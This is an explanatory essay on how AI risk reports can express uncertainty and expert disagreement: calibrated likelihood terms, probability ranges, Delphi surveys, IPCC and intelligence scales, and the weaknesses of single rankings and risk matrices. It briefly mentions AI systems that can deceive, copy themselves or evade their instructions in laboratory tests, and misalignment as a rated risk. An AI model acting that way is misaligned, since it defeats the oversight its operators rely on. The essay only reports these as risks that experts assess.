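# Reporting AI risks with calibrated uncertainty language and probability ranges instead of a single ranking

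## What a risk report has to tell a policymaker

In a risk report, experts tell a government what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments have long commissioned such reports on floods, medicines and nuclear plants, and since the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England they have commissioned them on artificial intelligence too. Over 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second in a series that grew out of that summit. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members released a preliminary report in July 2026, and a comprehensive one is due to follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

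*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a catalog of 1,725 risks, which Slattery and colleagues had drawn from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted mostly into 24 groups. A panel that has to cut down a list that long often ends with a single ranking of hazards, which the organizers produce by combining many experts' judgments. A minister can start at the top of the ranking but can't tell from it whether the experts agreed.

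Instead of a single ranking, authors can use calibrated language, meaning words such as "likely" that they tie in advance to fixed meanings or number ranges. They can also give a lower and an upper value for a probability, or print the experts' separate judgments side by side. It is unclear whether each of these formats would still show a policymaker that, say, economists and computer scientists disagree, or would leave only statements of what "may" or "could" happen, which are too vague to support a decision.

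### Hazard, probability, severity and expected harm

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

Suppose a country faces two hazards over one year. In the first, a popular chatbot gives wrong tax advice, which has a 50% probability and would cost taxpayers $20 million. In the second, criminals use AI to build an attack that halts card payments for a day, which has a 1% probability and would cause $1 billion in damage. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so both hazards have an expected harm of $10 million (0.5 × $20 million and 0.01 × $1 billion). Few finance ministers would treat them alike, because a country can absorb some bad tax advice every other year, while a day without card payments could cause shops and banks to fail.

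A risk report has to state the period each probability covers. If the chance of the payments attack is 1% in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack in five years is nearly 5%. Two experts who agree about the risk can therefore give different numbers if one is thinking of this year and the other of the whole period to 2030.

Severity is harder still, because many harms have no price. Saeri and colleagues used a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms. Whoever writes such a scale decides how many deaths are equivalent to a given financial loss before any expert answers a question.

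### Chance, thin evidence and disagreement

The 1% for the payments attack could stand for three quite different states of knowledge.

Suppose the country had good records from thousands of comparable years and networks, and an attack had succeeded in 1% of cases. That 1% would reflect real randomness. More study would not reveal whether an attack will succeed next year, but the government could budget for the loss.

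Now suppose nobody has ever carried out such an attack, and the same 1% is based on a single laboratory test and a good deal of judgment. One new experiment could move the estimate to 0.1% or to 10%. The sensible response may be to pay for the experiment, or to take a cheap precaution that the government can reverse later.

Finally, suppose ten experts answer, with five putting the probability at 0.1% and five at 1.9%. The average is again 1%, though none of the experts gave that figure. The first five put the expected harm at $1 million and the other five at $19 million, so if full protection costs $5 million, only the second group would consider it worth buying. An official who sees only the average will buy the protection without learning that half the panel would have advised against it.

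*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on climate assessment edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, makes similar distinctions. Model uncertainty comes from the settings and structure of a computer model, while conflict uncertainty arises when experts interpret evidence differently. Judgment uncertainty arises because a different panel, with another professional culture, might have reached a different verdict from the same studies. Averaging more answers from the same sort of people does not reduce judgment uncertainty. This is a concern for AI because the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed were 68% male and 79% from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than their colleagues who don't.

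A policymaker also needs to know whether experts disagree about facts or about values. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts who is exposed to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They regard the disputes about exposure as largely empirical, so better data could in principle settle them, and the disputes about responsibility as largely normative. For example, whether the firms that supply data and computing power should answer for harms that arise when many AI agents interact depends on one's view of blame and liability, which more data won't settle. Commissioning another study is therefore a reasonable response to an empirical dispute, but it only delays a decision on a normative one.

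### Why the disciplines split

The experts on an AI panel often specialize in different harms, over different periods, and have different ideas of what counts as evidence. Many computer scientists run controlled tests on AI systems and treat the results, such as a model evading its instructions, as evidence about what the next models might do. Economists tend to look for effects in figures on jobs, wages and prices, which arrive well after the change that caused those effects. Social scientists and lawyers often begin with harm to particular people, such as an applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejected, and work from interviews, field studies and case records. Lawyers also ask whose duty it was to prevent the harm. Security specialists have to assume that an adversary will look for the weakest point, so a single working attack can matter more to them than a long period without incidents.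 Forecasters put probabilities on questions with a closing date, rely on how often similar things have happened before, and expect someone to score their forecasts afterwards. An economist who finds no harm yet in the employment statistics and a computer scientist who expects it from models two years away may each be right about what they have studied.

These are tendencies, and experts within a discipline also disagree. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. A table with one row per discipline would hide this disagreement, just as an average would.

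The choice of whom to survey can by itself change the probabilities a report gives. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting in which subject specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) did. They still surveyed specialists, arguing that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. That is a fair reason, but they concede that their experts' probabilities may be less reliable as predictions.

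According to Bengio and colleagues, there is now robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on weaknesses in cybersecurity, whereas the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. Someone trained to trust field data will discount the second group of risks almost automatically. But by the time proof of a harm exists, it may be too late to prevent it, and a government that acts before then may act badly. Bengio and colleagues and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) both call this the "evidence dilemma."

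### How experts' judgments reach governments

One way to collect judgments is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see anonymous results and may revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to a famous colleague or going along with the majority. Saeri and colleagues ran theirs with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk they knew about, and could add written reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Because experts skipped risks outside their expertise, the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

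Delphi rounds clear up disputes that came from a misread definition. The disagreements that remain are more likely to be real, and Saeri and colleagues list several that "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". The organizers see these disagreements, but whether a government does depends on what the organizers publish.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works from published research instead of a survey. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. The fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) explains that hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the literature and that the IPCC does no research of its own. The scientists work in three groups: Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts, how people and nature can adapt,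 and who is vulnerable, and Working Group III covers mitigation, mostly cutting emissions.

The IPCC is relevant to AI risk reporting because it has spent decades trying to get physicists, ecologists and economists to express doubt in the same terms. Only Working Group I used formal uncertainty language in the first assessment, but all three groups now use shared scales of likelihood and confidence. The chapter *Uncertainty* recounts that critics find some scholarship, including small-scale anthropological studies and interpretive social science, almost impossible to fit to these scales, and that such work tends to be left out of the "key findings". An AI panel that borrowed the scales would risk leaving out much of what its social scientists and lawyers know.

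Few ministers read a full scientific assessment. They get its summary for policymakers instead. At the IPCC, government delegates go through this summary line by line with the scientists until they agree on it, but they don't do the same for the underlying chapters (IPCC 2024, *How does the IPCC approve reports?*). A single word can delay agreement. In 2021 the Saudi Arabian delegation objected to "unequivocally" in a headline statement on human influence, and accepted a compromise that referred to a warmer "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Authors learn to anticipate such objections, and the chapter *Uncertainty* describes them leaving some contentious statements in the main report, where they attract less scrutiny. Policymakers who rely on the summary may therefore never see a disagreement that a chapter states openly.

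### Calibrated language is not calibration

The terms "calibrated language" and "calibration" are often confused. In calibrated language, words such as "likely" have numerical meanings that are set in advance and that readers can look up. A hedge, by contrast, is a word such as "may" or "plausible" with no stated numerical meaning. Calibration describes a forecaster's track record. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them.

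A panel can define its probability terms precisely and still be poorly calibrated, or judge risks well but describe them vaguely. Nobody can yet check calibration for the gravest AI hazards. The five-year estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected in September 2025 run to September 2030, and several of the risks have no history from which to take a base rate. They therefore present their averages as a summary of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Readers can forget that caution when the wording is precise, because a numerical range looks like a measurement.

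### Two tests for a format

A report passes the disagreement test if a reader can tell who disagrees, by how much and about what. "The panel puts the chance of a payments attack at 1%" fails. "Experts disagree about the chance of a payments attack" is slightly better, but the reader still doesn't know whether the experts are 0.2 or 20 percentage points apart, or whether the dissenters are a single outlier or every economist on the panel. The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and its members state that their preliminary report represents "a broad consensus" which no member has to endorse on every point. From that statement alone, a reader can tell only that some members may disagree with some part of the report.

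A statement passes the use test if a busy reader can understand it and act on it. The plain 1% does well on this test, at least until somebody asks what it is based on. Full disclosure does badly because it gives the reader too many numbers. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 risks, in two scenarios, at five levels of severity, which makes 240 numbers even after averaging over all the experts. Printing each expert's answers separately would mean thousands of numbers.

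For one hazard, a careful author can satisfy both tests in a sentence such as "Five security specialists put the chance of a payments attack this year at 1.9%, five economists put it at 0.1%, and they disagree about whether criminals already have the tools." An official can act on that, at least by finding out whether criminals have the tools. An author who has to summarize 24 hazards in a few pages must leave some things out.

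## Single rankings of AI hazards and what they leave out

A single ranking gives only each hazard's position. The organizers of a panel usually produce it by giving every hazard a score, such as the experts' average rating of its severity, and sorting the hazards by score. Scores of 90, 89 and 12 produce the same ranking as scores of 90, 13 and 12. An official who sees only the positions can't tell whether the second hazard is nearly as severe as the first or only slightly more severe than the third.

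The official cannot tell how firm the positions are either. When two hazards score 90 and 89, replacing a few panel members could swap them. The ranking also hides how much the experts disagree. Suppose half of a panel ranks job losses first among 24 hazards and the other half ranks them last, giving an average position of 12.5. Deepfake scams would get the same average if half the panel ranked them 12th and the other half 13th. The panel broadly agrees about the scams, but at least half of it must be badly wrong about job losses.

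### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues reported far more than a ranking in their June 2026 Delphi study, which shows how much a ranking alone can leave out. Experts qualified if they had two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on other experts' recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks.

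For each risk they knew about, the experts spread their 100 points once under each of two scenarios for the five years to 2030. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. "Substantial" harm, the middle of the five levels, meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" began at a million deaths or $100 billion. The instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, required experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

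To get one score per risk, the authors numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighted by the points. For instance, 20 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial" and 30 on "catastrophic" give a mean severity of 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.4. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
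|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive, design weapons or copy itself) | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to cause mass harm) | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization (AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands) | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
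| False information (errors that AI systems spread unintentionally) | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Mean severity falls by only 0.05 from first place to fifth. Moving five of the 100 points from "severe" to "substantial" would lower a risk's score by the same amount. Three risks tie for the top score when rounded to two decimal places, yet PPC Land, a trade news site, called dangerous capabilities the "top-ranked risk" for severity.

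The probabilities of catastrophe are further apart, but their intervals, which account for chance in who joined the panel, overlap enough that all five include 17%. The overlap doesn't prove that the panel thought the five risks were equally likely to end in catastrophe. Many experts rated several risks, and if most of them gave weapons a higher probability than false information, that would still be good evidence of a difference.

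Sorting the top five hazards by probability of catastrophe instead of mean severity changes their order. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first to fourth, roughly level with AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones), which isn't in the top five by mean severity. Under pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

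All the experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most, which could include risks they hadn't rated. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th on this list but 20th by mean severity. The authors suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more prominent in their mind, or that experts weigh things the severity scale misses. The weapons and cyberattacks category came first, though only 26.8% of experts chose it. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of experts. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a set of interactive charts, ranks the risks by catastrophe, mean severity, concern and the effect of mitigations, so anyone arguing for a particular risk can choose among several rankings.

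These rankings also depend on who answered. The order can be distorted if some specialists are more alarmed than others, whereas a panel that was equally overworried about AI would give probabilities that were too high but in the right order. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be most worried about their own field. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. If the 34 are a particularly anxious group, their anxiety moves environmental harm up the list.

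The ranking also depends on how the organizers group the hazards. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both state weapons programs and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. If the organizers had split it into two equally likely and independent risks, each would need a probability of about 11% to keep the combined probability of catastrophe at 21%, and both would rank below false information.

### Where the experts disagreed most

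Experts' typical severity scores were close to "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no track record on which to base an estimate, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, than about harms such as cybercrime. The experts were therefore especially divided on two of the top five risks, dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

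The experts' written comments show how much they disagreed. One expert estimated a 40% chance of catastrophe from governance failure under business as usual, while the panel's average was 14%. On misalignment, one expert doubted that AI tools can yet form their own goals, while another considered catastrophe "quite likely" under business as usual.

Some experts seem to have read the severity scale differently from others. One pointed out that a year's unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if society were flourishing. Another argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than the catastrophic threshold. Anyone who counts financial losses this way can put a high probability on catastrophe without expecting mass deaths. An average of 15% could therefore combine the answers of people who fear a pandemic with those of people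 who have added up lost salaries, and a government would prepare quite differently for a pandemic than for unemployment.

The authors acknowledge weaknesses in the scale. After a trial with six experts, they raised the lower limit for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss no longer fits any level. They note that permanent authoritarian rule shares a level with one million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million. They also suspect that experts find security disasters easier to picture than slow social change. Small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, so the authors ask readers not to treat the low rating for AI welfare as a judgment that it is unimportant, a warning that a bare ranking would leave out.

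A policymaker can't tell from these results whether computer scientists and economists disagree. The study's supplement breaks the panel down by region, employer, gender and area of risk expertise. For example, it lists 102 experts from universities, 12 from government and 9 from leading AI companies. But it doesn't give their disciplines or report severity ratings separately for any group. The study's data are online, so other researchers could compare whatever groups the data identify, but they could compare disciplines only if the data also record what each expert was trained in.

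### When majorities go round in a circle

Instead of averaging scores, organizers could take two hazards at a time and ask which one most of the panel considers worse. This may not produce a ranking at all. Imagine a panel with equal numbers of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, who order three hazards from worst to mildest:

- Computer scientists: cyberattacks, job losses, disinformation
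- Economists: job losses, disinformation, cyberattacks
- Lawyers: disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses

The computer scientists and the lawyers consider cyberattacks worse than job losses, a majority of two to one. The computer scientists and the economists consider job losses worse than disinformation, and the economists and the lawyers consider disinformation worse than cyberattacks. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each group's own order is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

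A chair who needs a single top hazard can determine which one wins by choosing the order of the votes. If the panel first compares cyberattacks with job losses, cyberattacks win that vote and then lose to disinformation, which ranks first. If the panel starts with job losses and disinformation, job losses win and then lose to cyberattacks. A minister who sees only the result won't know that it depended on the order of the votes.

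Averaging scores, as Saeri and colleagues did, never produces a circular ranking, because numbers can always be put in order. But the result depends on how widely each group spreads its scores. If the lawyers give disinformation 10 and the other two hazards 2 and 1, while everyone else scores the three hazards 6, 5 and 4, disinformation comes first because the lawyers used more of the scale.

### How risk matrices misorder hazards

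Many organizations set priorities with a risk matrix, a table with probability on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as red, yellow or green in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists terrorism, highway construction and climate change among the areas where these matrices are used, and notes that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

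A risk matrix might score a probability as 1 if it is below 10%, 2 if it is between 10% and 50%, and 3 if it is higher. It might score a loss as 1 below $10 million, 2 up to $100 million, and 3 above that, and multiply the two scores to get the priority. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid, with a probability of 8% and a loss of $1 billion, then gets 1 × 3 = 3. A wave of AI-written insurance claims, with a probability of 60% and a loss of $20 million, gets 3 × 2 = 6. The claims rank higher, even though their expected loss is only $12 million, compared with $80 million for the grid attack. This happens because the matrix gives a probability of 8% the same score as one of 0.1%, and a loss of $1 billion the same score as one of $101 million.

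*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this "risk inversion" and illustrates it with an example from Cox involving fuel leaks and a US military standard. Inversion is a particular danger when the frequent harms are small and the grave ones are rare, as they often are with AI.

According to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), many people believe that the ratings in a risk matrix reflect an underlying numerical order. Cox worked out when they do, and the conditions are hard to meet. Suppose every red hazard must have a higher expected harm than every green one. The column for the lowest probabilities starts at zero, so every cell in it, even the one for the gravest losses, covers some hazards whose expected harm is close to zero. Those hazards would fall below some of the green ones, so no cell in that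 column can be red. Under this rule, a matrix can't give its top rating to a very unlikely disaster, however terrible, and some of the most serious worries about AI concern such disasters.

Mean severity has a related weakness. Experts who spread 100 points over five levels convey much more than experts who choose a single cell, but the numbers from 1 to 5 are evenly spaced and the harms they stand for are not. A risk certain to cost $1 billion scores 4 ("severe"). A risk equally likely to cost $10 million ("substantial") or $200 billion ("catastrophic") also scores 4, although its expected cost is about 100 times as high.

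### Why officials still want a list

Governments can't deal with 24 hazards at once, so someone has to choose which to address first. Saeri and colleagues cite the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says organizations must triage because their resources are finite. They also cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises weighting impact by likelihood to set priorities. Julian Talbot (2018) defends even the risk matrix as a practical tool. He argues that it keeps a workshop on track and directs decision-makers to the highest priorities, and that the discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating.

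Lists are also easy to repeat. The takeaways at the top of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* name the five "most severe" risks without their scores. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* presented the same five to business readers under a headline about urgency, though the panel hadn't rated urgency. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told Burnham that these are things experts consider "worth paying attention to now". A short list is good enough for drawing attention to risks. Once it is public, a parliament can also use it to ask why a hazard near the top has no budget.

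Some of the top places are more secure than the narrow gaps suggest, because the same three risks rank high on several measures. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization are in the top five by mean severity. They are also among the five risks that stay above a 10% probability of catastrophe after mitigations, and among the experts' five most common top concerns.

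A ranking is a poor guide to how much to spend on each hazard. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, ISO 31000 recommends effort in proportion to expected harm, which can't be worked out from rank alone. Officials also need to know what their money would change. Suppose a $10 million program would cut one hazard's expected harm of $100 million by 5%, or halve another's expected harm of $40 million. The program would prevent $5 million of harm from the larger hazard and $20 million from the smaller one. Experts in the Delphi study weren't asked which mitigations work, but its two scenarios give a hint. With mitigations, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and about 7 for power centralization. However, the authors caution that risks with higher starting values have more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different policies.

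A single ranking also implies that hazards compete for the same funding, when one may cause the others. Slattery described competitive dynamics to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Slowing a race between developers might also reduce the danger from weapons and false information, but a hazard's position in a ranking does not reflect that benefit.

### Tiers and rank intervals

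Organizers can keep much of the convenience of a list by sorting hazards into tiers, with no order inside each tier. The five risks in the table would share a tier, and officials could then choose among them by cost or feasibility. But a top tier for every risk with at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual would hold 18 of the 24 risks, which is little use to a minister who can tackle only three. A tier for risks that come near the top by several measures would be shorter and easier to defend. Any cut-off exaggerates the difference between hazards just above and just below it, so the report should print the scores next to the tiers.

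A rank interval gives the range of positions a hazard could plausibly hold, such as "1st to 7th". To calculate it, a statistician draws a new panel at random from the real one, allowing the same expert to appear more than once, and recalculates the ranking. After thousands of draws, the interval covers, say, the middle 95% of the hazard's positions. Officials can then see which positions are secure and which would probably change with a slightly different panel.

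Neither format shows when a panel is split. If half of a 100-member panel ranked job losses first and the other half ranked them last, nearly all the random draws would give job losses an average position between 10 and 15. Job losses would be placed in the middle tier, with an interval narrow enough to look reassuring.

Organizers could create a separate tier for contested hazards, using a rule announced in advance. A hazard might qualify if at least a quarter of the experts put it in the top six and at least a quarter put it in the bottom six. Job losses would then go in this tier, while deepfake scams would stay in the middle. A minister could read this page almost as quickly as a ranking and would know which hazards to ask about. The report would still need a line on each contested hazard, naming the groups on either side and the point they disagree on. This requires asking the experts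 for their disciplines and reasons.

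## Likelihood words with fixed numerical meanings

A report can name both sides of a dispute and still mislead its readers if "unlikely" means 5% to one side and 30% to the other. Calibrated language can prevent this if readers see the number range each word stands for. Intelligence analysts tried this approach decades before climate scientists did.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told their government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, said he put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then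 asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

The confusion within the board perhaps troubled Kent more than the official's misreading did. The members had reviewed and approved the text together without noticing that they disagreed. An AI panel that settles on "a serious risk" after a long debate may have missed the same kind of disagreement.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a chart to prevent this. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but dropped that version because the evidence was too weak for such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them. Their second chart began with the numbers and had only five grades: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take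 5). They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out variants such as "serious possibility". Kent hoped a plain "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but he saw it might not if analysts also used it for trivial matters.

Kent never got the agencies to agree on the vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general impression, and one accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that accompanied Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

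### The IPCC's nested categories

In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the three working groups still expressed uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II combined it with confidence (a judgment of how well supported a finding is), and Working Group III took another approach. Scientists from all three groups met in California in July 2010 to agree on common rules. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give this scale:

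| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so a probability of 65% could be called "likely". Authors shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

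Most of the categories are nested. "Likely" includes "very likely", which includes "virtually certain", so all three terms fit an outcome with a probability of 99.5%. The scale doesn't require authors to choose "very likely" over "likely" when both apply, though many readers will assume that they would. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that even when authors express high confidence in "likely", it isn't obvious whether they mean "likely but not virtually certain".

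The overlap lets authors be cautious without writing anything false. Dethier describes how IPCC authors used two studies to estimate how much greenhouse gases had warmed the planet between 1951 and 2010. The studies' 90% intervals implied that the warming was "very likely" between 0.5 and 1.3 °C. The authors called this range only "likely" because the studies didn't account for every source of error. If the probability is 90% after all, "likely" is still correct.

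### Separate bands in US and UK intelligence

Intelligence agencies use separate bands instead. ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, requires analysts to choose from seven bands. British analysts use the PHIA Probability Yardstick, which takes its name from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its ranges, most of which are approximate:

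| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

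An analyst who writes "likely" on either of these scales also rules out higher probabilities, such as 90%. This is more informative than the IPCC's "likely", but it makes caution harder, because an analyst who steps down from "very likely" to "likely" to be safe is asserting that the higher probability is wrong. The British bands also have gaps between them, and no term covers exactly 50%.

An event with a 40% chance is "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report, "unlikely" in a US intelligence assessment and "a realistic possibility" in a British one. An international AI panel therefore can't assume that officials already know its scale, even if they work with likelihood words every day. Some officials apply such a scale to hazards that AI could make worse. For the UK's national risk register, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses the British scale for malicious risks such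 as cyberattacks. Assessors estimate a percentage from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert it into a likelihood score from 1 to 5.

### Whose probability the word states

A minister who reads that a catastrophe is "unlikely" may want to know whose judgment that is. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to base a likelihood on statistics, computer models or expert opinion. Dethier argues that, as a result, the IPCC's likelihoods do not consistently represent either frequencies or anyone's beliefs.

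The IPCC has combined classical and Bayesian intervals under one likelihood word, although the two kinds of interval mean different things. A classical 90% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. For a Bayesian 90% interval, researchers assign a prior probability to each possible value and update it with the evidence. The interval then has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given those starting assumptions. For the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17 °C, a classical study gave 0.92–1.30 °C, and a third study gave 0.94–1.22 °C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three and called the result, 0.8–1.3 °C, "likely", though none of the studies had assigned a probability to that range.

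Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood measures only how compatible a finding is with the evidence, according to whichever method the IPCC's authors consider best. This lets the authors summarize a field in which scientists use different methods. But officials should be very careful about multiplying such a likelihood by a loss to calculate expected harm. The IPCC could instead state how strongly a reader should believe each finding, but it would then be interpreting research as well as summarizing it.

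A likelihood word in an AI report can obscure where the probability came from. "Very unlikely" might mean that a model evaded its instructions in 2 out of 100 laboratory tests, that a single forecaster gives a 2% chance of a disaster, or that a panel's estimates average 2%. The laboratory result is weak evidence of what will happen outside the laboratory.

If the word stands for a whole team's view, it can also hide disagreement within the team. In the example of the payments attack, five experts put the probability at 0.1% and the other five at 1.9%. All ten could sign a report that called the attack "very unlikely" and be using the IPCC's term correctly. The second group's estimate is 19 times the first's, but even a reader who knew the scale couldn't tell from the term that they disagreed. The term is defined, unlike the phrase Kent's board agreed on, but its range is wide enough to include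 both estimates.

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They also advise authors to decide early where they may need to describe a range of views. A panel that follows the first suggestion will already have the separate estimates it needs to show any disagreement.

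### How readers understand the words

Fixed meanings help only if readers use them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each term was meant to convey. One group had no guide, another could look at the IPCC's table, and a third saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". People's answers differed from the official meanings even when they had the table, and were closest when the numbers were in the sentence.

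*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the research to 25 samples of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages. According to a summary published by the IPCC (2016), people in every sample took the terms to be much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some of this error is almost inevitable for extreme terms, because a reader unsure what "very unlikely" means can guess far too high but only slightly too low. The error makes rare AI hazards look more probable than the experts believe they are.

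*Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, reports that agreement with the IPCC's ranges for likelihood terms rose from 28% to 54% when the numbers appeared in brackets after each term. Nearly half of readers' interpretations still fell outside the intended range.

Researchers also tested the US intelligence scale in an online experiment with 924 participants. Some saw the ranges in brackets, some could click to open the full table, some could hover over a term to see its range, and the rest had no guide. According to Dhami and Mandel, only about half of people offered a table or a pop-up use it. A key in an appendix takes more effort to reach than a pop-up, so it would probably help a busy official less than numbers in the sentence would.

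Translation adds to the confusion. *Lost in translation* found that British readers interpreted likelihood words somewhat differently from the IPCC's definitions. Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the definitions and varied more from person to person. An AI assessment for all UN member states would face the same difficulty.

The IPCC kept its scale. After the 2014 study, N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) that he saw no reason to change it. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, since the members of Kent's board hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, even though they interpreted it differently.

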